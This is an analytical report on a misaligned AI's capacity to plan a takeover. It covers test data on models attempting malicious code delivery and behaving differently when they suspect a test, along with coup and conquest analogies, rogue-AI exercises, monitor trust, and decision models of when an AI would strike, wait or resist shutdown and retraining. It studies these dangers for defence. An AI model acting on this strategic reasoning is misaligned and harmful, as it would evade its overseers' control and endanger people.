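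Researchers can also provoke misbehaviour in tests instead of waiting for it. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
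| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

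GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but more because of obstacles than scruples. A clean record can therefore reflect a lack of skill, and a more capable successor with the same inclinations might overcome those obstacles.

The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. Those models suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. They may behave better in general, or only when they think somebody is checking. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have attacked less often if it had believed that the targets were real. In 89% of its runs, it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

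Selection bias also exaggerates some dangers. Most of the detailed evidence comes from exercises in which agents had safeguards turned off and were told to hack something, and investigators have searched hardest for break-ins. The rates in such tests are a poor guide to how often an agent would attack anyone during ordinary work, such as doing a company's accounts.

A search cannot find a completed long-range plan by a model released too recently to have finished one. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June 2026, so by December nobody could have seen it complete a plan that takes a year.

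## Historical cases: defenders in unfamiliar conflicts

Nobody has ever had to fight off an AI takeover, so human defenders would be as new to that conflict as the AI. Premise 1 of the hopeful argument applies to them too. The outcome would depend on which side plans better and what other advantages each side has.

### How well people plan

Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk and philosophy, claims that almost nobody plans well over long horizons, including the people who worry most about the distant future. Dai's examples include Yudkowsky, who for years planned with MIRI to build the first AI with general human-level abilities and make it safe. Dai recalls warning Yudkowsky that this would probably fail and backfire, and thinks the plan helped inspire the founding of DeepMind and the race between AI companies that followed. If Dai is right, some of the people who had thought longest about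 the danger helped bring it closer. But it is hard to know how much difference the plan made, because we can't observe what would have happened without MIRI.

One respondent to Dai says people fail at long-range planning by default, because they get no feedback on it, but can train for it. The respondent suggests working full-time at something with quick feedback and doing long-range thinking on the side. This works only if practice with quick feedback improves people's judgement in work where they rarely get any. If that happens in people, it may happen in AI too, which would count against premise 2.

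Dai would like people to do more long-range strategy, but to do it tentatively and build up methods over time, as philosophers have for more than two thousand years.

### Small forces against empires

Hernán Cortés began his conquest of the Aztec Empire with about 400 Spanish soldiers, or about one for every 15,000 of the empire's roughly 6 million inhabitants. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Incas with about 180. Both forces later grew to more than 1,000, as Lakeman notes in *Conquest of the Incas* (2025).

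In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that an AI wouldn't need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. In his account, conquerors start small, persuade people to obey them, and gain allies from each victory for the next battle. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who captured ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 with weapons much like those of his opponents.

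Kokotajlo attributes these conquests to a modest lead in technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He doubts it, even though they would have known the country far better. But the warriors would also have lacked Cortés's claim to speak for a powerful foreign king, which may have won him audiences with local rulers, so the thought experiment doesn't isolate the effect of his skill.

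The technological lead may have been larger than Kokotajlo thinks. He points out that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that many of the soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. One critic of the essay cites a military historian who puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of the Old World. Another emphasizes horses, which let small cavalry forces rout thousands of soldiers. Later Inca armies, which were used to horses, did better in open battle, though they were much smaller.

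The main objection to the essay was that European diseases mostly caused the conquests. The critic who raised it cited Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, who have written well-known books on the subject. Kokotajlo answered that disease didn't help Afonso, and that even if the American empires lost 90% of their strength to it, they should still have crushed a few hundred men. On that assumption, Cortés faced odds equivalent to 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 15,000. The critic thought a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its power, because its chain of command collapses. He also objected that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports, not civilizations.

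The timing partly supports both of them. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered the Aztec capital and taken its ruler captive, but before he conquered the city in 1521. In Peru, an epidemic seems to have killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Disease therefore helped Pizarro partly by dividing his opponents.

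Local divisions also helped Cortés a lot. According to Kokotajlo, 98% of Cortés's army consisted of native allies. In the discussion after the talk, one participant cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* on the region's many hostile peoples, who were already looking for allies against the strongest local power. After the conquest, the Spanish mostly ruled through local elites and existing systems of tribute. Cortés had to recognize and use this opportunity, but he didn't have to create the divisions or design a government.

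This weakens premise 3, because an AI could also find rival human groups that want its help. Companies and governments already compete to use the best systems. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. The AI's human allies would supply much of the political skill it lacked.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors were skilled because they had practised, which is more encouraging for the hopeful argument. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been sailing around Africa and building forts for more than a century. The Aztecs and Incas had no comparable experience of strangers from overseas. Diamond has suggested that the Incas were unprepared for tricks such as Pizarro's kidnapping of their emperor because they lacked written history. Experience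 of first contact seems a better explanation, since Pizarro himself was illiterate, and the Aztecs had writing but still lost their ruler in the same way.

No AI will have that kind of experience with takeovers. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for the lack, but his cases can't test this, because the conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. An AI might also get relevant practice elsewhere. Developers can train models on conversations with millions of people, whereas few people have dealt with an AI that was trying to outmanoeuvre them.

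Defenders can learn from other people's defeats too. In the 1850s, Japan faced Western powers with far better weapons, and it modernized without being conquered. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay thinks Japan survived because it had no comparable disadvantage in diplomatic experience. Japan's leaders had also seen Britain defeat China about a decade earlier, which served as a warning.

We can't infer much about the odds from three successes. Kokotajlo mentions roughly six to twelve other expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and says that Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end. The Aztec and Inca empires were the only two of their size in the Americas, so there is no larger set of attempts on such empires to compare. The analogy also leaves out the defenders' greatest advantage over an AI, which is that they can switch it off and it needs their electricity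 to run. The Aztecs had no such control over Cortés.

### The expectation of winning

Like the plotters of a military coup, a misaligned AI would start inside the organizations it wanted to control. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government.

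These good odds are only for holding power for seven days, which is Powell and Thyne's threshold for a successful coup. Takeover means lasting control, which is much harder to achieve. The figures also exclude plots that never came into the open.

Plotters also choose when to act. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of being executed. If so, the success rate mainly reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and it can stay near one-half even as coups become rarer. We therefore can't use it to estimate an AI's chances, because an AI might accept very different risks.

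A coup's chance of success depends heavily on who plots it. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, studied 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts. Other officers, who mostly came from the lower and middle ranks and often commanded the fighting units, succeeded in 29%.

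*Seizing power* (Singh, 2014), based partly on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, explains a coup as a coordination game in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the winning side. Suppose there are 100 officers, and the side with more than 50 wins. If each expects the others to support the coup, they all join and it succeeds. If each expects the others to stay loyal, nobody joins and it fails. The officers, weapons and political opinions are the same in both cases, and only the expectations differ.

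Plotters therefore try to make victory look inevitable. A review in Australian Outlook describes how they bluff senior officers into thinking most of the army has already joined, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact". Generals do this better than captains because they have more connections and control more of the information that reaches other officers. The same tactic can defeat a coup. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in 1991, they had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the hardliners. The plotters lost confidence in their troops and called off the attack on parliament.

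Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the general theory but thinks Singh gives too little weight to beliefs and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. In Germany in July 1944, officers on both sides agreed that the army wouldn't follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, so the coup collapsed once people knew he had survived. In Japan in 1936, some senior generals wavered until the emperor, whom the rebels themselves considered divine, ordered the army to put down the revolt.

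Turkey's failed coup in 2016 is the case most relevant to AI. The rebels seized a major television station and announced their victory, as they should have under Singh's theory. But President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone, opposition parties condemned the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that nobody can monopolize information in a modern country. An AI that had broken into phone networks and could imitate any leader's voice might come closer to doing so than the rebels did.

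If success depends on who people expect to win, an AI might need less strategic skill than premise 3 suggests. Many people already believe that a superintelligent AI would be unbeatable, and defenders who expect to lose may not resist. Defenders could counter this by showing early and publicly that they can detect and stop such a system. Singh's theory also suggests that an AI's chances depend heavily on how much authority people give it. An AI that directs a country's communications and advises its generals would have advantages like those of a senior officer, whereas one confined to writing software would start as an outsider.

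Coups are a poor guide to how a conflict with an AI would end. Officers in a coup usually surrender when the other side seems to be winning, because both sides want to avoid wrecking the country they hope to rule. The officers can also expect a place under the new government. An AI might not care how much damage it caused, and officers would have little idea what life under it would be like.

### Exercises with a rogue AI

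*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants responded to a rogue AI in Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the policy research organization RAND ran four times in 2025. Across all groups, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts. One group consisted entirely of officials, and another included only one.

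Each exercise lasted two hours. Participants played the president's most senior national security advisers, and a staff member played the national security adviser, who led the meeting. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, with no known motive.

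Participants first wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and might move forces towards Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they would want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. An AI could exploit this uncertainty without a sophisticated long-range plan, for instance by making its attack look Chinese. Real governments may also hear about an incident late, as Australia did when it learned in September about a Medicare breach that had happened in June.

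All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, and some would come from foreign manufacturers. One group realized that the AI had probably compromised the communications needed to organize a response. Participants in every group wanted a way to attack the AI, and their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

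These results show that the participants felt unprepared, but not that they would have lost. Smith and colleagues decided in advance what the AI would do, so nobody tested whether it could have spread that far or how it would have reacted to a shutdown. The participants also had only two hours and didn't have to prepare, though an expert briefed them in each turn and took their questions.

Players in another exercise did decide that they had lost. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a game in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote. When the AI conspicuously went rogue, the players unplugged the servers all over the world, which took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to expand.

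That last judgement assumes the AI has the strategic skill that the hopeful argument says it will lack. A poor strategist hiding on a few computers might expose itself while looking for more computers. Still, the game shows that a shutdown can fail if it comes too late, even when everyone cooperates, and that copying itself early may help an AI more than planning well later.

Human defenders have had very little of this practice. RAND's Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios about advanced AI, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. That is less than one person's working year, and a group of 10,000 AI agents, like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, works as many hours in about eight minutes. Practice is spreading, though. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands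 and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

More hours of exercises wouldn't teach either side how a real conflict would go, because people invent the scenarios. But exercises can reveal simple gaps, such as a missing emergency phone line, and officials can fix them and test the fixes without waiting for a war.

### What defenders have at the start

Before any conflict begins, human defenders have most of the assets that matter:

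| Asset | What defenders can do with it | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations, chip factories and data centres | Deny an AI the electricity and machines it runs on | Letting AI operate them without human backup |
| Billions of people | Guard, repair and replace equipment by hand | Rival groups seek the AI's help, or people stop resisting |
| Governments, armies, courts and companies | Give orders that people are used to following | Decisions take too long, or insiders help the AI |
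| Control over what AI systems may do | Keep a system away from money, weapons and networks | Granting wide access because it is convenient |
| The power to shut systems down | Stop an AI before it spreads | The AI has copied itself, or people depend on it too much |
| AI tools of their own | Find security flaws and watch other AI systems | The tools fail or help the attacker |

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on the choices people make when they deploy an AI: what it is for, where it runs, what resources and opportunities it has to affect the world, and what it is authorized to do. Making these choices well takes much less foresight than outwitting an AI in a crisis.

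People could still give the assets away gradually. Suppose a power company lets AI run one more control room every year and dismisses the staff who used to run it. Each change saves money within months. Any harm appears only in a conflict that may never happen, so the company gets feedback on its savings but none on the risk. Dai thinks people handle this kind of decision badly, and an AI could benefit from that without planning anything.

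Dependence also makes it harder to use the power to shut systems down. Participants in Smith and colleagues' study worried about how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and asked for estimates that nobody had. A government that doesn't know whether a shutdown would interrupt food deliveries will probably hesitate, which gives an AI more time to spread.

### Trusting defensive AI

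If weak feedback makes AI a poor strategist, the defenders' AI tools will have the same weakness, but defenders may not need those tools for strategy. The humans Barak and Edelman describe, who are aided by short-term AI, would use it mainly for checkable work such as finding software flaws, and make the long-range decisions themselves. Developers can also stage thousands of attacks on their own systems and measure how many a monitoring tool catches. A misaligned AI has fewer chances to practise against real defences, because each attempt might expose it. But the staged attacks include only methods that a person or an AI has thought of.

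Officials would be most tempted to use AI for strategy in a crisis. If a rogue AI acted within minutes, they might ask their own AI systems whom to blame or which networks to disconnect, and they would have no quick way to check the answer. The results of Payne's war games and Jensen and colleagues' benchmark give little reason to trust such advice.

Defenders would also need to know whether their AI tools would help them or the attacker. In all four of RAND's exercises, at least some participants wanted AI-enabled cyberdefence, and the same groups struggled to understand the rogue AI's goals. The most capable defensive systems would probably come from the same few companies as the attacking AI, and might even be copies of it.

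An older, weaker model is easier to trust but may miss more attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusted model catches 60% of attacks. A stronger one catches 90% if it is aligned, but there is a 20% chance that it is misaligned and reports none. The stronger model then catches 72% on average, which is still more than the weaker one. Using both catches about 89%, if the attacks an aligned strong model misses are independent of those the weak model misses. These figures assume that a misaligned model does nothing worse than fail to report attacks. If defenders let it change passwords and security settings, it could also let the attacker in, and they might be better off with the weaker model alone.

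Defenders may do best to let the stronger model report problems but not act on them, and have people or a trusted model check its reports. A disloyal model could then hide attacks or raise false alarms, but it couldn't disable the defences by itself. To help an attacker for long, it would have to judge which attacks it could safely ignore and keep its reports convincing while people investigated the damage. That takes strategic skill, unless the defenders are too busy to check the reports.

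## Decision theory: acting or waiting when unsure of one's own skill

A misaligned AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over might try at once, wait for better odds, or give up. Its choice depends on what else it could do and on how its odds are likely to change.

### What the AI has to compare

In Carlsmith's account, an AI compares its best plan for seizing power with the best thing it could do instead. The choice depends on its odds of success, how satisfied it is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how much it dislikes failing. He gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, steal and live in hiding. She might want the money very much and still be better off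 keeping her job.

A single number can combine these attitudes. Let $V_S$ be the value the AI places on success, including whatever it has to do to get there, $V_F$ the value of a failed attempt and $V_N$ the value of never trying. Then

$$c=\frac{V_N-V_F}{V_S-V_F}.$$

On this scale, success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and never trying is worth $c$. Trying is better than never trying only if the chance of success is greater than $c$. Suppose the employee gives a successful theft a value of 100, prison 0 and her present life 60. Then $c$ is 0.6, and she would not try with a 50% chance of success. If failure meant only a rejected password, which she values at 50, $c$ would be 0.2 and she would go ahead with the same hacking skill and the same 50% chance.

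For an AI that already has nearly everything it wants, $c$ is close to 1. Bostrom imagined an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this plan looks much worse if there is even a 1% chance that it fails and people destroy the paperclip.

### How a decisive advantage simplifies the choice

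Carlsmith explains that most of this comparison no longer matters if the AI has a decisive advantage, as classic arguments about AI risk often assume. The AI needn't worry about failing, because it will almost certainly succeed. If it objects to killing people, it has so many options that it can probably find a way to take over without doing so. It only needs to slightly prefer a world it controls, and a great many goals could lead to that preference because power is useful for achieving them.

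Saklakov (2026) makes the same assumption in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. The AI earns a reward $r$ at every step and values each later step's reward at $\gamma$ times the one before. People shut it down with probability $k$ at each step unless it seizes control, which costs it $C$ once and always works. It gains by seizing control if

$$\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}-C>\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-k)}.$$

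With $\gamma=0.99$ and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, control is worth 99 times the reward for one step and cooperation about 50 times. The AI would therefore sacrifice up to about 49 steps' worth of reward to take over. Saklakov concludes that a far-sighted misaligned AI has a strong incentive to confront people even when the risk of shutdown is modest.

The conclusion is much weaker if a takeover can fail. Suppose, ignoring the cost $C$, that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. Since cooperation is worth about half as much as control, the AI needs at least a 51% chance of success. An AI with poor strategic skill might well have a lower chance than that. But if the risk of being shut down while cooperating rises to 10% per step, cooperation is worth so little that a chance of just over 9% is enough. Threatening to shut an AI down can therefore make it more willing to attempt a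 takeover.

### The value of waiting

Nothing improves with time in Saklakov's model, so the AI either confronts people at once or never does. In reality, an AI might gain skill, computing power or allies by waiting, but it might also lose its chance to act. Let $s$ be the probability that it keeps that chance and $q$ its probability of success if it acts later. If $q$ is greater than $c$, waiting is worth

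$$sq+(1-s)c.$$

The AI should act now if its present chance of success is higher than this. Suppose that chance is 20%, and that waiting would raise it to 60%, but the AI has only a 20% chance of still being able to act by then. If never trying is worth 0.05, waiting is worth $0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.05=0.16$, so the AI should act now. If never trying is worth 0.3, waiting is worth 0.36, so it should wait. Keeping $q$ at 0.6, the value of waiting is:

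| Chance of keeping the opportunity ($s$) | If never trying is worth 0.05 | If never trying is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.57 |

An AI with a 20% chance of taking over today would act at once only in the top left case. People might prefer that to the bottom row, where the AI waits and has a 54% chance of eventually taking over. The top right case is better still for people, because the AI waits but will probably lose its opportunity, so the chance of a takeover is 12%. Defenders therefore gain most by making an AI likely to lose its opportunity while also giving it something to lose, perhaps through a bargain that raises $c$.

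If the AI's chance of success $p(t)$ changes gradually and it risks losing its opportunity at a constant yearly rate $h$, it should keep waiting as long as

$$p'(t)>h\,\big(p(t)-c\big).$$

The left side is how fast the AI's chance of success is improving, and the right side is what it risks by delaying. Suppose its chance is now 30%, $c$ is 0.05, and $h$ is 0.5, which means about a 39% risk of losing the opportunity within a year. The AI should wait only if its chance is growing by more than 12.5 percentage points a year. If $c$ is 0.25 instead, the threshold falls to 2.5 points a year.

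An AI that gets little feedback on strategy may improve at it slowly, which makes waiting less attractive. But its chance of success could still rise quickly if people put it in charge of more computers, factories and weapons. And if that chance is below $c$, the AI has no reason to try yet, however slowly the chance is growing.

### Reasons to hurry

In an online post about premature takeover attempts, Ben Millwood considers the weakest AI that could realistically take over. Millwood suspects it might be worse than people at many kinds of thinking and far better at others, much like the AI in the hopeful argument. Such an AI might be unable to protect its goals from further training, which would give it a reason to act before it was ready.

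An AI that hides its aims might earn high rewards whatever those aims are, so one theory is that training would not change them. Millwood replies that training would not favor keeping them either, and could change them by accident. The AI might learn to manipulate its own training to prevent this. But if that is harder than attempting a takeover, the AI would have to decide whether to attempt one while training could still change its aims.

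A misaligned AI might accept a slightly altered goal in return for becoming much more capable. But the altered AI might then accept another small change, and so on, until nothing of the original goal remained. Developers could also abandon the model for unrelated reasons, such as a better model or a new chief executive.

In a 2025 interview, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives similar reasons for an AI to act early. A model may expect to be replaced by a successor with different preferences. People may use AI to improve their safety research, or become alarmed and coordinate a strong response. An AI could also be impatient, and prefer a riskier attempt now to a safer one later. But waiting would let it become a larger part of the economy and gain control of more machines.

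Some of this pressure comes from each side's fear of the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the advantage and AI expects them to try to shut it down. Precautions by either side then give the other a reason to strike first. In Saklakov's model, peace is unstable if the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, because people who know this will try to shut it down first.

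Greenblatt thinks the pressure on a misaligned AI to act early could help defenders. If defences are improving faster than AI, a misaligned model must either do useful work while its chances of success decline or take a risk that might expose it. People who caught it could use the case to persuade others and to test new defences. The argument fails if AI is improving faster than the defences. Greenblatt also worries that people would dismiss even a clear escape attempt as strange behaviour or as a problem with one company's training.

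### Skill at knowing when to try

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI knows its chances of success. In an online discussion about warning shots, one participant distinguished three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one can take over. All three could improve gradually. But if AI gets good at deception and at judging its chances before it is able to take over, it will stay hidden until it expects to win, and its first attempt will probably succeed. The participant compared this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew has turned against the captain.

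An AI that develops the ability to judge its chances last may attack too soon and reveal itself. If its skill at deception lags behind its other skills, people may discover its aims before it attacks. Whether people get a warning therefore depends on the order in which an AI develops these skills, even if it improves gradually.

Another participant expected AI, like humans, to deceive people for smaller gains long before it could take over. This participant gave a 90% chance of a warning comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, 60% for something causing major damage and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates were conditional on AI becoming capable of such harm before anyone had solved the problem, and on its abilities growing without a sudden jump.

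The incidents of 2026, such as Mythos 5's attack on a software project, fit the expectation that there would be smaller warnings. But those agents had no known aims beyond their tasks, so the incidents don't show whether an AI with long-term aims would be equally careless about hiding them.

Weak feedback should affect the three skills differently. A model can practise deceiving people in short conversations, but it can't make a series of takeover attempts to learn how reliable its estimates of success are. It would have to rely on judgement carried over from other tasks.

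### What models know about their own abilities

Overconfidence was common in models tested in 2025 and early 2026. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted success on 77% of tasks but succeeded at 22%. Estimates the agents made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, even though the agents had less information before starting. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the most accurate probabilities.

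*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) showed that overconfidence affects what models choose to do. The researchers offered models a series of nine programming contracts, any of which a model could turn down. A model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

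All the models overestimated their chances of success, but given those estimates, their decisions were roughly consistent with maximizing expected value, with some aversion to risk. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose, though it got little better at predicting which contracts it would fail. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

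More experience of a task didn't always help either. When Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances throughout longer software jobs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on jobs they would complete, but it also rose on jobs they would fail. An AI like this might begin a takeover with reasonable doubts and lose them partway through.

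Poor self-assessment also makes some kinds of deception harder. An AI might try to seem less capable by deliberately giving wrong answers on a test. To reach a particular score, it has to know which of its other answers are right. An overconfident AI gets more of those wrong than it expects, so it scores lower than it intended. Barkan and colleagues think people could probably detect this.

These weaknesses may not last. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reports that leading models released since early 2024 have shown a growing ability to assess their confidence and act on it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a way to train this ability directly. The agent repeatedly estimates whether it will complete a task, and training compares those estimates with the outcome. Reinforcement learning already records successes and failures, so the method needs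 no extra data. After this training, a weak agent's confidence reliably predicted early in a task whether it would succeed.

Developers have good reason to want an agent that can judge its own limits, because it can ask for help before it wastes hours on a job. But if that judgment carried over to takeover, a misaligned AI would be less likely to attack too soon. Making AI more honest about its limits could therefore also make a warning shot less likely.

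### The most overconfident AI acts first

Even if AI systems judge their chances correctly on average, the first to attempt a takeover will probably be one that overestimated its own. Economists call this the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains it in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the example of an auction. The winning bid often comes from whoever overestimated the item's value most, so the winner may have paid too much.

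Suppose each AI system has a 10% chance of taking over and acts only if it believes its chance is above 30%. Suppose also that its estimates follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To act, it has to overestimate its chance by more than two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. With $n$ independent systems, the chance that at least one acts is

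$$1-(1-0.023)^n.$$

This is about 21% for ten systems and about 90% for 100. Each attempt still has only a 10% chance of success, so the first will probably fail.

Overconfidence makes a warning very likely here, but it also creates a risk of takeover. If all 100 systems knew their true chances, none would act yet. If every system that overestimates its chance makes an attempt, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, there is about a 20% chance that at least one succeeds. The first failure serves as a warning, which is useful only if people act on it. If they respond by stopping all the other systems, the risk of takeover falls to about 9%.

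A sensible AI might correct for the curse. Suppose it knows that the true chance averages 10% across systems, with a standard deviation of only 5 points. An estimate of 30% is then much more likely to be a mistake than a sign of unusual strength. The best corrected estimate is about 14%, so the AI should wait. But to make this correction, it has to know how unreliable its estimates are, and it gets little feedback on that.

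The attempts can also come much too early. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) imagined 1,000 AI systems that each need ten years to prepare. Their estimates of that time are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. In repeated simulations, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years. With ten systems, it came after about 7.5 years. The first attacker had a decent chance of being ready only when there were three systems.

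This result can change if AI improves over time. When titotal spread the releases over five years, with later systems needing less time to prepare and estimating that time more accurately, the first attack still usually came from an early system that was years from being ready. But when the earliest systems needed 100 years to prepare and the latest only one, the later systems attacked first and were ready. The early systems were still overconfident, but they expected to need so long that better systems attacked before they did.

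A failed attempt could also set off others. If surviving AI systems expect a crackdown, their chance of keeping the opportunity might fall from 0.9 to 0.2. With $q$ at 0.6 and $c$ at 0.05, this lowers the value of waiting from 0.545 to 0.16, so a system with a 20% chance of success would act instead of waiting. Defenders might face several more attacks within days of surviving the first.

Even AI systems with the same aim could spoil one another's plans. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several well-meaning agents can take an initiative that affects them all, and each acts on their own judgement, they will take it more often than is best for the group. This happens because the most optimistic agent can go ahead even if the others would not. Misaligned AI systems could reduce this problem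 by comparing judgements before any of them acted, but their messages might expose them.

One commenter doubted that the winner's curse would give much protection if companies were good at blocking early attempts. The first attempt to get past the safeguards might then come from an AI strong enough to succeed. The blocked attempts would still be useful warnings, but only if the companies noticed what they had blocked and told others.

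### Copies that share a mistake

The 90% figure depends on the systems making independent mistakes. If all 100 are copies that form exactly the same estimate, there is a 2.3% chance that all of them act, and otherwise none does. If half the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as training, the chance that at least one acts is about 38%.

Copies are therefore much less likely to produce an early warning. Carlsmith notes that they will also tend to be all aligned or all misaligned, so if one wants to take over, the others probably do too. Each might still want power for itself, in which case sharing weights wouldn't give them a shared goal.

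In practice, copies wouldn't form identical estimates. They would work on different tasks, see different information and sometimes answer the same question differently, as the models did in Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios. One AI could also estimate its chances many times. If the errors in those estimates were independent, 100 estimates by one AI would be as likely to trigger an attempt as one estimate by each of 100 separate AIs. But it would probably repeat much of the same error each time.

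### AI that doesn't weigh its options

All of these calculations assume that an AI compares its options and acts on the result. Carlsmith lists several conditions for this to lead to a takeover attempt. The AI must be able to plan, its plans must guide its behaviour, and it must stick to them. It must also consider seizing power, and care about results far enough ahead for that power to be useful.

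Some AI systems may act without weighing the consequences properly, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. An AI might also seek a little more computing power or freedom at each step, and end up in control without deciding to take over. A rule for choosing the best moment to strike would be of little help in predicting when either kind of AI becomes dangerous.

Commenters on Millwood's post disagreed about how common such behaviour would be. One expected the first AI capable of takeover to be imperfectly rational, so that some systems would act too early and others would wait too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would behave quite rationally. The first commenter replied that an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and future versions of itself, because training might never have rewarded it for getting those right.

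The contract experiment gives the model some support, since the AI systems in it responded sensibly to their estimated chances. But they were deciding whether to risk a dollar, and an AI's values might matter far more when the prize is lasting control. titotal imagines an AI that values success enough to accept one-in-a-million odds, which makes $c$ practically zero. Learning that it is a poor strategist wouldn't stop this AI from trying, unless it thought waiting would improve its odds. The late gambles in Payne's war games followed a similar logic.

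## Decision theory: alternatives to an attempt at takeover

A misaligned AI that knows it is an unreliable strategist could, instead of attempting a risky takeover, trade with people, leave the attempt to a more capable successor, settle for a small but safe gain, practise on minor acts, or stick to steps whose results it can check. People can influence this choice because they decide what the AI would gain by cooperating.

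### Rights as a reason to cooperate

At present, an AI can't make a binding bargain. Its developer owns it, can take anything it earns and can break any promise to it without legal consequences. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use a simple game to explain why they think this could push a misaligned AI towards conflict. Each side can either attack the other or leave it alone, and shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by people.

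| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have been better off in peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down doesn't help much either, because people would be tempted to withdraw it before the AI grew too powerful, and the AI would know that.

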